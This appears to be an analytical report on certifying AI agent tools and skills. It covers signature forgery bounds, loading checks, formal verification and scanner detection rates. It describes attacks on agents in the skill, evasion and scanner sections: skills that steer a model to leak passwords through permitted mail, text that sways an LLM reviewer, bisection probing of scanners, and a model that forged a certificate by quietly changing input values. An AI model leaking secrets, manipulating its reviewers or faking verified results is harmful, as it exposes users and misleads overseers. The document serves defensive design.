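A forgery guarantee is a promise that a host won't accept a tool as certified unless the issuer certified it. Cryptographers can prove such promises under stated assumptions, and an issuer can reuse most of the proof. The issuer still has to decide which facts its signature covers, because an attacker can change any fact that the signature leaves out.

### Forgery as a game

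Cryptographers define security through a game between an attacker and a system, and then try to show that the attacker almost never wins. For tool certificates the game has four steps:

1. The issuer creates a key pair and gives the public key to the host and the attacker.
2. The attacker submits any tools they like and receives certificates for them. They can study each certificate before choosing the next tool.
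3. The attacker hands the host a package and a certificate.
4. The attacker wins if the host accepts the package and the issuer never signed it together with the certificate's statement, meaning the property, method, result and everything else the certificate asserts.

These rules favour the attacker. A real issuer refuses to certify tools that fail its examination, but here the attacker can get anything signed. Any unsigned pair also counts as a win, even a useless one. But the second step is realistic, because tool authors choose what they submit and keep the certificates they receive.

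Goldwasser, Micali and Rivest (1988), in *A Digital Signature Scheme Secure Against Adaptive Chosen-Message Attacks*, presented a signature scheme that withstands this kind of attacker. Someone who obtains signatures on messages of their choice, picking each after seeing the earlier signatures, can't forge the signature of even one further message. The standard name for this property is existential unforgeability under chosen-message attack (EUF-CMA), where "existential" means that a forgery of any message at all counts. *Quantum Security of Cryptographic Primitives* (2017) defines the attacker's "advantage" as the probability of winning:

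Adv(forge) = Pr[the attacker produces a valid signature on a message the signer never signed]

The scheme is secure if this probability is negligible for every attacker with a realistic amount of computing time.

Certificates give the attacker one more way to win, because the issuer signs a hash of the package and not the package itself. Suppose the attacker wins against a host that recomputes the hash as it should. Then either the issuer never signed the certificate, so the attacker has forged a signature, or the issuer signed it for a different package with the same hash, which is called a collision. There is no third possibility, so

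Pr[win] ≤ Adv(forge) + Adv(collision).

*Federated Trust for Embodied Robot Capability Marketplaces* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026) derives the same bound for packages of robot software. Collisions matter because a malicious author chooses both packages, and could submit a harmless one while keeping a harmful one with the same hash. For SHA-256, the general method of finding a collision takes about 2¹²⁸ hash computations, which is infeasible.

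### "Negligible" as a number

*Verification Across Intellectual Property Boundaries*, by Chaki, Schallhart and Veith, gives the formal definition of "negligible". Let f(n) be the attacker's chance of success, where n grows with the length of the key. Then f(n) is negligible if, for every polynomial p, it is smaller than 1/p(n) once n is large enough. For example, 2⁻ⁿ is negligible, but 1/n¹⁰⁰ isn't. The definition describes how quickly the risk shrinks as keys get longer, so it doesn't give the risk for a key of a particular length.

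Ed25519, the signature scheme that both Qin and colleagues and Metere use, has a fixed length. According to its project page, *Ed25519*, the best known attacks take more than 2¹⁴⁰ bit operations on average, and an attacker who does only a fraction of that work succeeds with a probability of about the square of that fraction. A million machines, each performing 10¹⁵ bit operations a second, would complete about 2¹⁰⁰ in forty years. That is a fraction 2⁻⁴⁰ of the work, so their chance of forging a signature would be roughly (2⁻⁴⁰)² = 2⁻⁸⁰, or one in 10²⁴.

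This figure rests on the best published attacks. *DSig* (2024), a paper on fast signatures for data centres, also relies on a proof by Brendel and colleagues, but such proofs show only that forging a signature is at least as hard as solving some mathematical problem. *HDP* (2026), a protocol for recording who authorised an agent's actions, identifies the problem as computing discrete logarithms on a particular curve. Nobody has proved that this is hard, and a large enough quantum computer could do it.

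### What the issuer must sign together

The proof protects only the bytes that the issuer signed. For the invoice reader, they should include seven things.

| Left out of the signature | What an attacker can then do |
|---|---|
| Tool bytes (through their hash) | Attach the genuine certificate to a package that also copies every scan to the attacker |
| Manifest | Add their own server to the declared destinations, so that the host permits connections to it |
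| Covered property | Replace "sends data only to declared destinations" with "safe for payment data" |
| Examination method | Turn an automatic scan into a line-by-line review of the code |
| Result | Turn "failed", or "passed with two open findings", into "passed" |
| Version | Relabel release 1.2.0, which has a known flaw, as 1.4.0, so that the host installs it as an update |
| Date | Present a three-year-old examination as a recent one |

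One signature should cover all seven. If the issuer signs the hash and the result separately, an attacker whose tool failed can combine that tool's signed hash with a signed "passed" from another tool's certificate, and both signatures will be valid.

Chaki and colleagues avoid this in a protocol for suppliers who don't want to show customers their source code. A sealed server on the supplier's premises runs the customer's verification tool on the source code, compiles the code, and signs the resulting program and the verdict as a pair. The security proof assumes, for contradiction, that a supplier can, with more than negligible probability, make the customer accept a pair the server never signed. It then converts that supplier's method, step by step, into a program that breaks the signature scheme. If the signature scheme and the encryption are secure, no such supplier can exist.

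The customer in this protocol also signs the compiler and the verification tool, so the supplier can't substitute a more lenient one. An issuer of tool certificates could similarly protect the "method" field by including the hash of its scanner and detection rules, since a phrase such as "security scan" could describe almost any program.

Designers can easily leave a field unsigned by accident. In the system that Qin and colleagues built, the signature file lists the signer's name and the signing date, but the signature covers only the hash of the package. Anyone can alter the name or the date without invalidating the signature. The installation check ignores both fields, so its decision isn't affected. However, an operator who opens the file to see how old the signature is would be relying on a date that anyone could have written.

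Sometimes several parties add statements in turn, for instance a scanner, then a reviewer, then a marketplace. In *HDP*, each new signature covers all the earlier entries and their signatures, so changing, removing or reordering an entry breaks every signature after it. But no later signature covers the final entry, so the chain alone doesn't show whether someone has removed entries from its end. An attacker could use this to remove a reviewer's objection if it came last. The host therefore needs to know in advance how many entries to expect, or whose entry should come last.

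### Five marketplace games

Qin and colleagues study marketplaces where publishers sign their own robot software. Each operator keeps a folder T containing the public keys of the publishers it trusts. In strict mode, the operator's installation gate accepts a package m with signature σ and public key pk only if

Verify(pk, SHA256(m), σ) succeeds and pk is in T.

They divide the possible attacks into five games and simulated 1,000 attacks in each.

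| Game | The attacker's move | What the gate relies on | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rogue publisher | Signs a malicious package with a key the operator doesn't trust | The list of trusted keys | 1,000 |
| Tampering | Alters a trusted publisher's package on its way to the operator | The signature and the hash | 1,000 |
| Forging | Fabricates a trusted publisher's signature without having the key | The signature | 1,000 |
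| Revocation | Offers a package from a publisher whose key the operator has removed | The current list of trusted keys | 1,000 |
| Downgrade | Offers an old, vulnerable release with its genuine signature | A minimum version set by the operator | 966 |

Only tampering and forging are attempts at forgery. Rogue and revoked publishers produce valid signatures, and the gate refuses them because the operator doesn't trust their keys. This needs no cryptographic assumption, but it depends on how well the operator maintains the list of trusted keys. When Qin and colleagues added a rogue publisher's key to one of three test installations, that installation accepted the malicious package while the other two still refused it.

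In a downgrade, the operator trusts the publisher's key and the package is exactly what the publisher signed, so nothing is forged. An attacker who did the same with an old tool certificate wouldn't win the certificate game, but the department would still end up with the flawed release.

By default, the gate refused no downgrades. When the operator turned on an extension that sets a minimum version, it refused 96.6 per cent. All 34 packages that got through had a version label with unusual spacing or a pre-release suffix, which the gate's comparison misread. The refusal rate therefore depends on how often such labels occurred in the trials, and a second set gave 97.6 per cent. An attacker who knows about the fault can look for an old release with such a label and might get through every time.

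For this reason, Qin and colleagues call the rate a property of their implementation and decline to "promote it to a security bound". A bound has to hold for any attack, but this rate holds only for the mix of attacks the testers chose.

The perfect scores in the other games are also limited evidence. A thousand refusals in a thousand trials are statistically compatible with a failure rate of up to about 0.4 per cent, far higher than one in 10²⁴. The latter figure comes from the mathematical argument, and the trials only check that the program follows it. Qin and colleagues slightly overstate the result when they claim that the gate wins these four games "with probability 1", since their own bounds leave a negligible chance of successful tampering or forging. They also describe their arguments as informal and leave machine-checked proofs to future work.

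### Metere's seven loading checks

The signature check is only one of seven that Metere requires before a skill loads:

1. The host parses the manifest and rejects it if it contains unknown fields or lacks a required one. Otherwise an author could add a field that the examiner's program ignores but the host's program obeys.
2. The host looks up the signer in its list of trusted signers, which stops a rogue publisher.
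3. It verifies the signature over the manifest and the skill's content together, which stops tampering and forging.
4. It compares the skill's classification label with the signer's clearance. A signer whom the operator has cleared only for public material can't sign a skill that carries a secret label.
5. It compares the same label with the clearance of the person running the agent.
6. It compares the verification level claimed in the manifest with the highest level that the signer may attest.
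7. It registers the declared powers, marked with the verification level, with the gate that controls what the agent can do.

The verification level in the sixth check grades the evidence about a skill's behaviour, from "unverified" up to "formal". Suppose an operator trusts a contractor to sign skills but not to vouch for how they behave, and the contractor signs a manifest that gives a skill the level "tested". The contractor is on the list and the signature is genuine, so the second and third checks pass. Without the sixth, the host would accept that level and stop requiring human approval for irreversible actions within the skill's declared powers.

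Issuers of tool certificates need a similar limit. A host might trust a laboratory to report the results of automatic scans but not to certify a formal proof. No signature scheme can enforce that distinction, because the laboratory signs both with the same key.

A host that implements this scheme literally cannot perform the sixth check. Metere defines the entry for a trusted signer as a key identifier, a public key and a maximum clearance. Until a developer adds a maximum verification level to the entry, the host has nothing to compare the claim with.

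The rule against downgrades is also separate from the seven checks. The host rejects an old manifest if it has already seen a newer one for the same skill. A newly installed host hasn't seen any, so it would accept the old one. The minimum version in the robot marketplace avoids this weakness because the operator sets it directly.

### Values the checker should compute

An issuer that protects its key and signs every field can still certify the wrong thing if the author supplies a value that the issuer should have computed. *Structural Certification for Reliable Physical Design with Language Models* (Vyas and Stoev, 2026) calls this forgery too, although its experiments involve no signatures. In the paper's system, a language model proposes physical designs, and an ordinary program, called the engine, certifies or refuses them.

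In one task, the model receives two orbiting objects with fixed masses of 36 and 29 suns and has to verify that their "chirp mass" is 50. The chirp mass is (m₁m₂)^(3/5) / (m₁ + m₂)^(1/5), which comes to 28.1 for this pair, so the engine should refuse to certify the claim. With what Vyas and Stoev call a bare validator, the model itself supplies the two masses and the claimed result. It can quietly change both masses to about 57.4, for which 50 is correct, and the engine then certifies a correct calculation for the wrong objects. With a derived check, the engine takes the masses from the task and calculates the chirp mass itself, so the model can't change the masses or the result.

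They ran three tasks of this kind five times each with the model Gemini 2.5 Flash, at different temperatures (a setting for how random the model's choices are). In one condition, they restored an old bug that granted a certificate as soon as any intermediate check passed. They also gave 25 impossible tasks from five scientific fields to Gemini and Llama 3.3 70B.

| Condition | Forged, bare validator | Forged, derived check |
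|---|---|---|
| Three tasks, temperature 0 | 10 of 15 | – |
| Three tasks, temperature 1 | 6 of 15 | 0 of 15 |
| Three tasks, temperature 0, old bug restored | 3 of 15 | 0 of 15, in each of two versions |
| 25 tasks, Gemini | 2 of 25 | 0 of 25 |
| 25 tasks, Llama | 1 of 25 | 0 of 25 |

These counts are fairly weak evidence by themselves. Vyas and Stoev wrote the tasks, and fifteen runs of three tasks aren't fifteen independent attempts, especially at temperature 0, where a model tends to repeat itself. The bug should have made forgery easier, yet fewer forgeries occurred with it than without it. A count of zero can also mean that the attacker was incapable of forgery. A much smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, forged nothing even with the bare validator, because it never reached a verdict.

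Vyas and Stoev treat their zeros as checks that the program works as designed, not as an estimated forgery rate. They base the guarantee on the design, which gives the model no way to write the value under test. That argument is convincing as long as the engine reads the task correctly. A certificate also covers only the engine's equations, which may not describe the physical world completely.

An issuer that accepts the invoice reader's hash, file list or connection log from the tool's author has the same flaw as the bare validator. The issuer should hash the package it received, list the files itself and record connections in its own sandbox.

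The author can still supply material that the issuer can check. In the protocol by Chaki and colleagues, a supplier may submit a mathematical proof along with the source code to help the verification tool. A wrong proof doesn't produce a false pass, because the tool checks it. For each value, the issuer has to ask whether a false one could turn a fail into a pass.

*Notarized Agents* (Figuera, 2026) applies similar reasoning to records of what an agent has done. A compromised agent can falsify its own log, so the service that receives the agent's call signs a receipt instead. For the invoice reader, receipts from the text-recognition service could show which scans arrived there. They couldn't show whether copies also went to an undeclared server, because the attacker who runs that server has no reason to issue receipts.

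### Stolen keys and wrongful certificates

The certificate game gives the attacker everything except the issuer's private key. An attacker who steals the key can sign any statement about any tool, and the host's checks will all pass unless they limit what that issuer may certify. Like Metere, Figuera assumes that attackers don't have the keys of honest signers.

Once an issuer discovers that its key was stolen, every host has to stop trusting that key. In the robot marketplace, an operator has to delete the key from each installation by hand, and the thief can keep publishing malicious releases to any installation that still has it. Qin and colleagues note that the registry at least refuses to replace a version it already holds, so the thief has to publish under a new version number.

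Hosts also need to know which of the issuer's earlier certificates they can still trust. They can't rely on the date on a certificate, because the thief can write any date and sign it. Figuera handles the same problem for receipts with a transparency log, a public record that allows additions but no changes. An entry counts as older than the theft only if the log received it before the theft, whatever date the signer wrote. An issuer could log its certificates the same way, but someone would still have to work out when the theft happened.

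Another defence is to require several signatures, such as two out of three, from organisations that keep their keys separately. A thief with one key would then have to steal another key or forge another signature. Qin and colleagues repeated their five games under two such rules and measured the same refusal rates as with one signature. None of the games gives the attacker a stolen key, so these results don't show how well the rules limit the damage from theft. The only support for the rules is the argument that one stolen key would not be enough.

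An issuer can also sign a false statement with its key, through carelessness or because someone has bribed an employee. This isn't forgery under the rules of the game, since the issuer did sign the pair. For example, an employee might examine one build of the invoice reader and paste the hash of another into the certificate. The sealed server of Chaki and colleagues prevents this mistake, because the same machine examines the code, builds the program and signs the result. A bribed employee who can change the examination is harder to stop. A public log may help outsiders notice a certificate that the issuer should not have signed, but some hosts may have loaded the tool by then.

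Finally, the forgery guarantee doesn't cover what a tool does. Qin and colleagues compare their games with two well-known attacks. In the first, discovered in December 2020, intruders got into the system that built SolarWinds' network software, and the company signed the malicious updates and distributed them to about 18,000 customers. In the second, in 2024, a maintainer who had spent roughly two years gaining the trust of the XZ Utils project, which produces widely used compression software, put a back door into two releases. Neither attack fits any of the five games, because a gate that trusted these publishers would have found their signatures valid. Qin and colleagues suggest that requiring several signers would have made both attacks harder, but for XZ Utils only if each signer had actually reviewed the code. The reviews would then have provided the protection, and the signatures would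 have proved only that the reviewers had approved the release.

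## The evasion guarantee and its limits

An evasion guarantee is a promise that a tool that violates the covered property won't receive a genuine certificate. The issuer can base a guarantee against forgery on the difficulty of a mathematical problem, but it can base an evasion guarantee only on its examination of the tool, so the strength of that guarantee depends on the kind of evidence the examination collects.

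### Evasion as a game

As with forgery, a game makes the promise precise:

1. The issuer publishes the covered property, the examination method and the permitted environments, meaning the hosts, agents, tasks and inputs for which the certificate is supposed to hold.
2. The attacker submits a tool. The issuer examines it and signs a certificate if it passes.
3. The attacker may revise the tool and resubmit it as often as the threat model allows.
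4. The attacker wins if a tool received a genuine certificate and violates the covered property in at least one permitted environment.

Let P be the covered property and E the set of permitted environments. For a single submission of a tool T,

Pr[evade] = Pr[T passes the examination, and T violates P in some environment in E].

The word "some" matters because harm often depends on where the tool runs. *RuntimeTickets* (Gao, Liu and He, 2026) describes a skill that writes a report and e-mails it to whoever the user's task specifies. A malicious version also sends that person the file of passwords and keys from the user's workspace. An issuer that tested both versions in a workspace without such a file would see no difference in their behavior. The hidden counter in the invoice reader likewise causes harm only in an environment with more than five hundred invoices.

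The word "permitted" prevents an attacker from winning by pointing to a machine that somebody else had already taken over. The issuer chooses how large E is, and a small E makes the promise easier to keep but less useful. If the certificate covered only installations that process up to forty invoices, the counter would never fire, but the limit would be too low for any accounts department.

A secure signature scheme doesn't help the issuer win the evasion game, because the attacker doesn't need to forge a signature. The proof against forgery fully applies even to an issuer that signs every tool without examining it, since the forgery game already lets the attacker obtain certificates for any tool. Yet every malicious author evades detection by this issuer with probability 1.

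A careful host can load a harmful tool with a valid certificate only if someone forged the certificate or the tool passed the examination. Therefore

Pr[the host loads a certified tool that violates P] ≤ Adv(forge) + Adv(collision) + Pr[evade].

If the chance of forgery is around 10⁻²⁴ and the chance of evasion is 0.05, their total is effectively 0.05. A longer key would not noticeably reduce it.

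### Repeated attempts

The earlier calculation for twenty submissions is one case of a general formula. If each of n independent attempts passes with probability p, the probability that at least one passes is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, which is about 0.88 for p = 0.1 and n = 20. To keep the total risk at 5 per cent over twenty attempts, the issuer can let through at most about 0.26 per cent of harmful submissions. An issuer that lets through 1 per cent can allow only five attempts under the same limit.

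Real attempts aren't independent, and the formula can err in either direction. An automatic scanner returns the same verdict every time on the same bytes, and often on a slightly altered copy. Suppose p = 0.1 because one attacker in ten knows a trick the scanner can't detect. The other nine can each submit twenty cosmetic variations and fail every time. A randomly chosen attacker's chance of success then stays near 0.1, so the formula's 0.88 is far too high.

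For an attacker who learns from the results, 0.88 may be too low. *PACE* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a paper on supervising agents' tool calls, assumes an attacker who adapts to every outcome. Such an attacker can learn even from a bare pass or fail. Suppose the attacker's tool contains 32 unusual pieces of code, and one of them triggers the rejection. The attacker can submit a harmless tool containing half of them, then halve whichever group contains the trigger and test again. Five submissions are enough to find it. A limit on attempts should therefore count all of an author's submissions, including those that pass.

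### What review, testing and proof each license

Metere's four verification levels set what the host may let a skill do without asking a person, based on the evidence about that skill. The levels differ on irreversible actions, which the host can't undo by itself, such as sending an e-mail or making a payment.

| Level | Evidence | Irreversible actions within the declared powers |
|---|---|---|
| Unverified | None | A person decides on each one |
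| Declared | A trusted signer has examined the skill and attests that it stays within its declared powers | The host approves them automatically and logs them |
| Tested | The skill has also passed a trial with hostile agents | As for "declared", but the host ends the session if its log doesn't match the observed changes |
| Formal | A program can check a proof that the skill stays within its declared powers | As for "tested" |

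Most of the relaxation comes with the step from "unverified" to "declared", which is supported only by what Metere calls the signer's professional reputation. An attacker who wants a skill to send mail without a person's approval only needs to fool one reviewer, without passing a trial or getting round a proof.

A reviewer can read parts of the code that no test would reach, including a hidden counter. But the review covers only what the reviewer understood, and a skill's text doesn't determine what the agent will do. In *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action*, Taneja and Weber (2026) had an agent follow the documentation of 39 skills in a sandbox. Of the 144 commands it ran, only 2 appeared word for word in the documentation. About 50 others (34.7 per cent) performed a class of action found in none of the code examples in the skill's documentation.

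Taneja and Weber work for a company that develops software for checking commands at run time, and they tested one agent on skills that weren't written to deceive. They also report that the commands the agent improvised were never in a more severe class than the documented ones. This is some reassurance for a reviewer of honest skills, but it is little evidence about malicious ones, because a malicious author would try to make a dangerous command look mild.

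If the issuer uses a language model as the reviewer, the skill's author can also write text that influences the review. Li, Wang and colleagues call this problem "trust inversion", in which the reviewer judges the skill by reading a specification that the attacker wrote.

Testing shows what the tool did in particular runs. *SkillSentry* (2026) describes carrying out the same task with and without the skill from matching starting states, so that the examiner can attribute a difference to the skill. One harmful effect found this way is enough to refuse the certificate. A clean run is much weaker evidence, however high the examination's measured detection rate, because harmful code may run only when triggered.

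Metere's level "tested" also covers less than its name suggests. In the trial, several agents receive instructions that push them to delete and alter files, and the examiner then applies Metere's comparison of changes with log entries. The hostile party is the agent, whereas in the evasion game it is the skill's author. The comparison detects changes to files but not copies of them, so, as Metere acknowledges, it would miss a skill that read data and sent it out through a channel that bypassed the log. The invoice reader's covered property is about where data goes, so passing this trial would be almost no evidence that the property holds.

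### What a proof covers when a model reads the skill

When Metere defined the level "formal", no method existed for reaching it. Metere (2026), in *Methods for Formal Verification of Agent Skills*, proposes one. It starts from the fact that a skill acts in two ways. Its scripts run as ordinary programs, while a language model reads its instructions and decides which calls to make. The method has three parts:

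1. An analyser works through each script without running it and computes a set of effects that includes everything the script could do on any input. If that set lies within the declared powers, so does everything the script does. When a script builds new code and runs it, the analyser has to assume that it could do anything, so such a script can't pass.
2. Every call from the model goes through a dispatcher, which refuses any call that needs an undeclared power. A type checker, a program that checks how other programs use their data, verifies that only calls within the declared powers can get through.
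3. A search program looks for any session, up to a fixed number of calls, in which something changes without an approved entry in the log.

Metere gives the example of a skill that fetches a web page and summarises it. The manifest declares two powers, but the analyser finds that the script also writes to a cache folder. The operator can rewrite the script or declare the extra power. In the example, the operator declares it, and the skill passes.

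This is a useful check on careless authors, but a malicious author also writes the manifest and can declare whatever powers the attack needs. Metere replies that such a manifest would be conspicuous. That is true of an invoice reader that declares the power to make payments, but a mail skill that declares the power to send mail would surprise nobody.

Metere assumes that the model may issue any call, and doesn't try to verify the model. The proof therefore covers exactly two things: the scripts have no effect outside the declared powers, whatever their input, and the host never carries out a call from the model that needs an undeclared power. The model can still choose which declared calls to make, when to make them, whom to address and what to put in them. It can also use an ordinary message to the user to reveal anything it has read, since sending that message needs no power.

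Metere's formal definition is stronger than this. It requires that no undeclared power appear anywhere in the record of a session, even in a call that the host refused. A hostile model can violate this just by attempting a call that uses an undeclared power, and the dispatcher can't prevent the attempt. The proof supports only the narrower claim about calls that take effect, which is the claim users need.

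In another respect, the definition is too weak. It compares kinds of power, such as network access, but leaves out details such as the server's name, so a tool that declared one server and contacted another would satisfy its literal wording. The worked example does compare servers and folders, and an issuer would have to do the same for the invoice reader, because that tool's covered property is entirely about destinations.

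The same omission undermines Metere's limit on leaks. If a skill declares |D| powers, a hostile model can supposedly leak at most log₂(|D| + 1) bits per call, or about 1.6 bits for two powers. But this counts only the information conveyed by which power the model chooses. If one of the two is sending mail, the body of a single permitted message can contain an entire password.

Metere's software is also weaker than the method. The theorem about scripts requires an analyser that never misses an effect, but the default analyser searches for listed text patterns and can miss a network call that matches none of them. The default search program tries every possible sequence of calls, which Metere considers practical for up to eight calls and ten powers. The worked example covers a hundred calls and uses a specialised solver instead. A certificate at this level should therefore name the analyser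 and state how many calls the search covered, because readers will otherwise assume that the theorem applies when it may not.

### Two skills with the same evidence

Li, Wang and colleagues prove that some evidence can never justify leaving a tool's permitted calls unsupervised. Their example is a mail skill whose code always calls the same function, which sends a message with a given body. The skill has two variants with identical code and interfaces but different written instructions for how the model should compose the body. The safe variant's instructions prescribe a fixed template, while the leaking variant's instructions tell the model to copy a password from the material it is working with.

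Before anyone uses the skill, a "gate" looks at the evidence and decides whether the host must keep supervising outgoing mail or may let it through unchecked. To define when a gate is sound, Li, Wang and colleagues imagine running the agent twice in the same context, changing only the secret. If the mail doesn't depend on the secret, an observer can't tell the two cases apart. They measure the difference by the total variation distance d, which is 0 if the two cases produce the same distribution of messages and 1 if an observer can always tell them apart. A gate is sound with tolerance δ if its decisions guarantee that

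d(mail sent with secret s₀, mail sent with secret s₁) ≤ δ

for every skill it may have to judge, every context and every pair of secrets. The same has to hold for every other route by which data can leave.

The theorem has two conditions:

- C1: The evidence leads to the same judgement on two variants with the same code and interface, and one of them is safe. "Safe" means that d = 0 in every context, even if nobody supervises the mail.
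- C2: The attacker can bring about a context in which the other variant, unsupervised, has a distance greater than δ.

If both hold and the host supervises all other routes, every sound gate that relies only on this judgement has to keep supervising both variants. This is because the gate receives the same judgement on both variants, so it must decide the same way on both. If it lifted supervision, the leaking variant would exceed the tolerance in the context that C2 provides, so the gate wouldn't be sound.

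Suppose the evidence for the mail skill is a proof that its code never reads a password. The proof is correct for both variants, because in the leaking one the model, not the code, reads the password. If the model follows the template faithfully, the safe variant meets C1. In the leaking variant, different passwords always produce different messages, so d = 1 and C2 holds for any tolerance below 1. The honest author of the safe variant therefore gets no reduction in supervision.

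This is a serious problem for Metere's "formal" level. Both variants stay within the declared power to send mail, so both could pass all three parts of the method, and the host would then stop asking a person before it sends a message. The host would need another way to check what each message contains. Metere does place a scanner for confidential data below the dispatcher, but catching the password would depend entirely on that scanner, with no help from the proof.

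The theorem doesn't apply if the evidence separates the variants. A reviewer who reads the instructions and notices the line about copying a password separates this pair. But C1 requires only one pair that the method can't tell apart, and the attacker writes the text. A method based on reading is exempt from the theorem only if no rewording can turn a safe skill into a leaking one without changing the judgement. Li, Wang and colleagues don't claim that such a rewording exists for every method based on reading.

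It also doesn't apply when the code determines everything the tool sends. Suppose the invoice reader sent the text-recognition service the same message every morning to ask whether it was available. An analyser could prove that neither the content nor the timing depended on a secret, and the host could safely stop checking that message. But the agent chooses which scans the tool uploads. Before the host could safely stop checking those, the issuer would have to show that the agent's choice doesn't depend on the secret, which no analysis of the tool's code can establish.

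Another exception is a host that trusts a publisher by name. This may be reasonable, but the host then relies on the publisher's honesty and has no new evidence about the skill. Soundness here is a worst-case requirement. An issuer that promises only a low failure rate isn't claiming soundness, so the theorem doesn't contradict that promise.

The evidence missing before use becomes available just before each call, when the host can see the actual message, its recipient and the user's request. Li, Wang and colleagues run their own check at that point, and an adaptive attacker failed to get past it in a small test.

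### The property checked and the property intended

An examination can also correctly answer the wrong question. Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues (2026) found this problem in certificates for machine learning models in *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice*. In the schemes they studied, a company proves to an auditor that its model has some property, such as accuracy, without revealing the model. It uses a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method for proving a statement without disclosing anything else.

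The attack can be described as a game, and this description applies to any kind of product. Let x be the product, S the audit data, f the predicate the auditor checks, and F the property the auditor cares about. L describes what the attacker wants from the product.

1. The auditor draws the audit data S, and the attacker sees it.
2. The attacker submits x.
3. The attacker wins if f(x, S) = 1, F(x) = 0 and L(x) = 1.

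The product passes the audit but lacks the intended property and serves the attacker's purpose. In one example, an insurer wants a model that rejects most claims but must prove to an auditor that the model is accurate. The insurer builds its training data from the audit cases with their correct answers, and surrounds each one with near copies labelled "reject". A decision tree trained honestly on these data answers the audit cases correctly and rejects almost everything else. In experiments with public data sets, this kind of attack produced a model with over 99 per cent accuracy on the audit data and less than 30 per cent on fresh data from the same source.

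The cryptography worked correctly throughout, proving the true claim that f held on S. Luck and colleagues examined nine published schemes and judged three vulnerable, and another three vulnerable if the auditor uses public data. Most of their experiments used decision trees, and they describe their neural network results as preliminary, but the underlying mistake doesn't depend on the type of model.

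For the invoice reader, S is the set of forty sample invoices and f is "the tool made no undeclared connection while processing them". F is "the tool makes no undeclared connection in any permitted environment", and L is "the attacker receives invoices". An author wins this game by writing a tool that recognises the sample suppliers.

Luck and colleagues close the gap by having the company commit to its model before the auditor draws fresh data. To commit, the company publishes a value that fixes the model without revealing it. If the auditor wants an error rate of at most t and accepts a measured rate of up to t + δ on n fresh cases, the chance of accepting a model whose true rate exceeds t + 2δ is at most 2e^(−2nδ²). With 10,000 cases and δ = 0.02, that chance is below 0.1 per cent. With forty cases and the same δ, the bound is greater than 1, so it provides no guarantee.

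An issuer of tool certificates can follow the same order by hashing the package before it picks the sample invoices. The invoice reader's threat model already requires new samples for every submission, and Luck and colleagues give a reason for this rule. They doubt that any audit can be secure if it reuses data that the company has largely learned, and their attack worked even when the company knew only a small part of the data.

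Fresh samples still guarantee only average behaviour. Suppose the tool leaks data only when it reads an invoice with a certain supplier number, which occurs on one genuine invoice in a million. An issuer that tested 10,000 fresh invoices would have about a 1 per cent chance of including one, but the attacker can send the department an invoice with that number at any time. The model auditors' F describes typical data. Because a malicious author chooses the data, the covered property has to hold for every permitted input, which sampling can't establish.

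The predicate and the property can also differ when nobody is attacking. Taneja and Weber searched 66,192 published skill versions and found 705 skills whose instructions tell the agent to download a script and run it in one step, but which three scanners and the marketplace's own AI judge had all rated clean. On their reading of two common security standards, many organisations forbid this practice. One publisher accounts for 506 of the 705. Taneja and Weber checked 100 of the skills by hand and found that 92 did contain the instruction, and none of those showed any sign of malice.

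The scanners' task was to find malicious skills, so they weren't wrong about these. But a department that forbids downloaded scripts needs to know whether a skill runs them, and a verdict of "not malicious" doesn't show that.

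## How well tool examinations catch malicious tools

In 2026 several research groups tested scanners, programs that check a skill for malicious content before anyone installs it. An evasion guarantee depends on this kind of examination. The best scanners caught more than 90% of the malicious skills in large mixed collections, but a scanner could catch almost all the malicious skills in one collection and miss almost all of those in another. None of the groups measured detection rates for MCP servers, so the figures are only indirect evidence about a tool like the invoice reader.

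### Six scanners on the same skills

*Demystifying Detectors Guarding Agent Skill Hubs* (Yang, Ying and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of six scanners on 886 malicious and 591 harmless skills from seven collections. Marketplaces use four of the scanners, and the other two are community projects. Researchers had written 643 of the malicious skills as test cases. Yang and colleagues kept the original labels for these but checked the skills from real marketplaces by hand, and counted a skill as malicious only if its author meant to compromise the user. In one collection only 95 of 157 supposedly malicious skills met that standard, and in another 148 of 193 did.

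They left out skills whose intent they couldn't determine and well-meant skills that could still do damage. An issuer has to decide about those too, so its results would probably be worse.

Besides recall, the share of malicious skills that a scanner flags, three measures are useful for comparing scanners. The false positive rate is the share of harmless skills that it wrongly flags. Precision is the share of flagged skills that really are malicious. F1 combines precision and recall:

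F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

It equals 1 for a scanner that makes no errors, and is close to 0 if either precision or recall is close to 0. Some of the scanners use a language model, and Yang and colleagues tried each of these with three models. The ranges in the table show how much the scores varied with the model.

| Scanner | Method | Recall | False positive rate | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
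| ClawHub-Mod (OpenClaw) | Fixed rules | 7.4% | 0% | 0.139 |
| skillscan-security (community) | Fixed rules | 85.1% | 50.4% | 0.771 |
| Skill Scanner (Cisco) | Fixed rules | 36.1% | 12.0% | 0.501 |
| Skill Scanner (Cisco) | Rules and model | 88.1–95.1% | 16.6–17.8% | 0.885–0.919 |
| SkillSpector (NVIDIA) | Fixed rules | 52.0% | 17.3% | 0.636 |
| SkillSpector (NVIDIA) | Rules and model | 68.7–94.2% | 7.0–22.2% | 0.793–0.902 |
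| AI-Infra-Guard (Tencent) | Agent reads the files | 79.8–87.5% | 7.3–13.6% | 0.864–0.898 |
| skill-vetter (community) | Agent reads the files | 92.4–94.6% | 6.3–30.8% | 0.879–0.943 |

Skill-vetter with the model Qwen3.6 had the highest F1, missing 62 malicious skills and flagging 37 harmless ones. With GPT-5.4, it caught slightly more malicious skills but flagged almost five times as many harmless ones.

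A poor scanner can still have a respectable F1. A program that flagged every skill in this sample would have a recall of 100 per cent, a precision of 60 per cent and an F1 of 0.75. The F1 of skillscan-security is 0.771, which is hardly better. It also failed to finish scanning 53 skills, all of them malicious, and Yang and colleagues excluded those from its rates. Counting them as misses would lower its recall to 80.0 per cent. An issuer should therefore treat a failed scan as a reason to withhold the certificate.

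### What causes the errors

Scanners that use only fixed rules miss attacks that the rules don't describe. In one of the seven collections, the malicious skills mostly use ordinary language instead of code. With rules alone, Cisco's scanner caught 7.5 per cent of them and SkillSpector caught 11.8 per cent. With Qwen3.6 added, Cisco's scanner caught 96.8 per cent and SkillSpector caught 64.5 per cent.

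When scanners that consult a language model miss a malicious skill, they have usually detected the malicious content but rated it as minor or dismissed it. This accounts for 64 to 90 per cent of their misses, depending on the scanner. AI-Infra-Guard, for instance, detected a financial skill's instruction to bias company valuations, but classed it as a compliance matter outside its scope. An issuer could catch some of these skills by having a person read the findings as well as the verdict.

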